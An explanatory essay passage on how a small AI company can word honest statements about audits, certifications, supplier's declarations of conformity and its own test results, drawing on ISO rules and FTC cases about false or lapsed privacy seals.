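> As of 1 December 2026, Quillmoor does not have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Norhaven Certification is auditing our AI management system against the standard. It finished reviewing our documents on 20 November and raised four points we must address. The second stage, with interviews and checks of our records, starts on 18 January 2027. Norhaven may refuse a certificate. The audit covers how we develop and support Quillmoor Reply. It does not cover the AI tools our sales team uses or measure how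 accurate the product's answers are. No outside body has tested their accuracy. In our own test of version 2.3 in November, two engineers, one of whom had helped to build the product, judged 31 of 500 answers to be wrong. We have no SOC 2 report or ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and we have not hired anyone to assess us for either. We chose ISO/IEC 42001 first because two customers asked for it. Our operations director will update this statement within ten working days of Norhaven's decision, whatever it is, or if we postpone or stop the audit.

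The short statement "Quillmoor is ISO compliant" leaves out which of ISO's many thousands of standards the company means and who decided that it complied. A reader who knows about the audit may assume that the auditor decided this, but the auditor hasn't reached a decision.

"SOC 2 ready" would be worse, because Quillmoor hasn't hired an accountant. At most, "ready" means that the company, a consultant or a piece of software has gone through a checklist and predicted that an examination would go well, though the accountant might disagree.

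In the third case, a university has tested the product once:

> As of 1 December 2026, no outside body has certified our company or Quillmoor Reply 2.3. We have no ISO/IEC 42001 or ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and no SOC 2 report. In August 2026, three researchers at Eastmere University spent six days testing version 2.1. They had the same access as our customers and tried to make it reveal other tenants' personal data, which it did in 3 of 240 attempts. They did not test its accuracy or the security of our servers. We paid the university £8,000 and saw the report before publication, but we could not change it. We link to the full report below. We added a new filter in version 2.2, which the university has not tested. In November, two of our own engineers made 240 new attempts on version 2.3, and none succeeded. The lowest quote we received for ISO/IEC 42001 certification was £24,000, which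 we cannot afford this year. We will decide in April 2027 whether to pay for certification or another outside test. Our head of engineering will update this statement after that decision and with each new version.

Here, "independently validated by Eastmere University" would be misleading. The researchers tested an older version for one kind of failure and found it, but "validated" suggests that they approved the product.

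The statement about the filter needs care as well. If the filter had changed nothing and the model still leaked data in 3 of every 240 attempts on average, the chance of 240 failures in a row would be:

(1 − 3/240)^240 ≈ 5%

The clean result is therefore fairly good evidence that the filter helps, if the engineers were as skilled and determined as the researchers. It doesn't show that the leaks have stopped. The wording "none succeeded" is accurate, but "we have fixed the problem" would overstate the result.

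The third statement contains the most evidence, though someone reading quickly may like it least because it is the only one that reports a data leak. In the first two cases, the product might leak just as often, but nobody has checked.

### Why "self-certification" is the wrong term

A developer that has checked its own product might describe itself as "self-certified". ISO/IEC (1996) advised against this term in a guide to suppliers' declarations, and the guide's successor, ISO/IEC 17050-1, calls it "deprecated". ISO/IEC's reason is that readers may confuse it with attestation by a certification body. The term is also a contradiction, because certification is by definition done by a third party.

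Even BSI, on its shop page for *BS EN ISO/IEC 17050-1* (2010), the British edition of the same standard, tells manufacturers that the standard will allow them to "self-certify".

The correct term for a company's own, or first-party, attestation is a supplier's declaration of conformity. It is meant to assure readers that an identified object meets stated requirements and to make clear who is responsible for that. The company goes through the same stages as an outside assessor would, using its own staff or paying a laboratory for some of the tests. An authorised person then signs the declaration, which identifies the issuer, the object, the requirements, the date and any limits on its validity. The company keeps the evidence, and reviews or withdraws the declaration if the product or the requirements change.

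The standard has separate clauses on the declaration's contents, form, accessibility and continuing validity, as the listing for NSAI's *I.S. EN ISO/IEC 17050-1* (2010) shows. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 17050-2, covers the supporting documents. The declaration doesn't have to be a separate sheet. The 1996 guide allowed suppliers to print it in a catalogue, an invoice or a user manual.

Quillmoor could, for example, declare that version 2.3 deletes tenants' questions within 30 days, as its published data specification requires. A customer could hold the company to that and ask for the deletion records. A declaration that the product is "safe" would be much harder to support, because Quillmoor would first have to find or write requirements that define the word.

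A declaration can be more useful to a buyer than a vague reference to an audit, since somebody has signed it and it concerns a specific requirement. But it doesn't make the assessment independent, so Quillmoor should publish the declaration alongside the statement that it has no external attestation.

### ISO's rules on claiming certification

If Quillmoor passes its audit, it can't say ISO has certified it, because ISO writes standards but doesn't certify companies. The company should refer to the standard by its correct number and use the mark of an accredited certification body instead of ISO's logo. ISO warns that it will take legal action against misleading use of its trademarks.

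The certification body also has rules for its mark. Bureau Veritas, a large certifier, tells clients with certified management systems that the mark "covers your management system, not your products". So Quillmoor shouldn't put the mark on the screen where tenants read the drafted answers. It could accurately write, "Norhaven Certification has certified Quillmoor's AI management system for developing and supporting Quillmoor Reply against ISO/IEC 42001:2023." The company should add the expiry date, and remove the sentence if the certificate lapses.

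### US cases on false and lapsed seals

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. It has brought several cases alleging false claims that an outsider had checked a company or that a certification was current. The companies in these cases settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

| Company | What it claimed | What the FTC alleged | What the settlement required |
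|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve companies, including BitTorrent and three American football teams (2014) | Current certification under Safe Harbor, a scheme for moving personal data from Europe to the US | They had let it lapse | No false claims about taking part in privacy or security schemes |
| TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals for websites (2014) | That it rechecked the companies with its seals every year | It skipped the yearly check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013 | A payment of $200,000 and no false claims about its certification process |
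| SkyMed, which sold emergency travel plans (2020) | A "HIPAA Compliance" seal on its website, named after the US health privacy law | No government agency or other outsider had reviewed its compliance | No false claims about such schemes, and a security programme with an outside assessment every two years |

The Safe Harbor cases show how a true claim can become false without anyone changing it. The companies had once been certified, but they left their claims in place after their certifications lapsed. A statement therefore needs an owner and a review date. Under Safe Harbor, companies "self-certified" to the US government each year, so many of them could have kept their claims valid by doing little more than filing the renewal.

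SkyMed's seal is the closest parallel to the badges on AI companies' websites. According to the FTC, the seal gave the impression that somebody had reviewed the company's practices, though it was only an image with two words on it. A small developer that designs its own "ISO 42001 compliant" badge runs a similar risk. SkyMed later had to pay for the kind of outside review its seal had implied.

The TRUSTe case is a warning to companies that hold a genuine seal, because a customer could have displayed one in good faith after TRUSTe had stopped checking. The best protection is to publish the date of the last assessment, which the company can confirm from its own records.

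These cases concerned privacy and security. California and Illinois both ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only by frontier developers, so a false claim by Quillmoor would fall under general consumer and contract law.

### Does candour penalise small developers?

One objection to these statements is that honest companies will lose business by making them. A housing association comparing two suppliers might see "no outside body has tested this product" on Quillmoor's page and "ISO compliant" on its rival's, and choose the rival. Yet the two companies might be equally careful, or the rival might have done no testing. Large companies can avoid the problem by buying a certificate, so mostly small companies would lose business.

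California's SB 53 states that the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and it limits the disclosure about third-party evaluators to large developers. The EU code lets smaller companies ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation.

But buyers need to compare suppliers, which they can't do if each supplier chooses what to mention. The same California law contains a finding that developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent enough, and that reporting should be "mandatory, standardized, and objective". Outside groups already try to make such comparisons. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) sets out the EU code's rules beside models from eight developers, including Anthropic and Alibaba Cloud. Nobody is likely to do this for thousands of companies like Quillmoor unless the companies supply the information in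 a common form.

The objection is strongest when one company is candid and its competitors aren't. It is much weaker if everyone answers the same questions, because Quillmoor's "none" then appears beside its rival's, and Quillmoor's 500 test questions count in its favour. The simplest fix is for buyers to send every supplier the same short form, with a separate box for each part of the statement, and to treat a blank box as a worse answer than "none". Online software marketplaces could do the same. A small company could complete the form in an afternoon, at a tiny fraction of the cost of an audit.

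Until buyers do this, Quillmoor will probably lose a few sales by being candid. It can limit those losses by putting its own test results near the top of the page and inviting customers to repeat the tests. A vague claim may lose the sale anyway, since a serious buyer will ask about certificates before signing and learn that there are none.

Companies could still lie on a common form. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes this argument about the largest developers. It quotes a report on frontier AI policy commissioned by California's governor, which found that "transparency alone is insufficient" and pointed to the tobacco industry's record of distorting the evidence. This is a good argument for independent audits of frontier developers. When the developer is a company of 12 people, the buyer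 could do a proportionate check by writing the statement into the contract and asking to see the records behind one or two of its claims.
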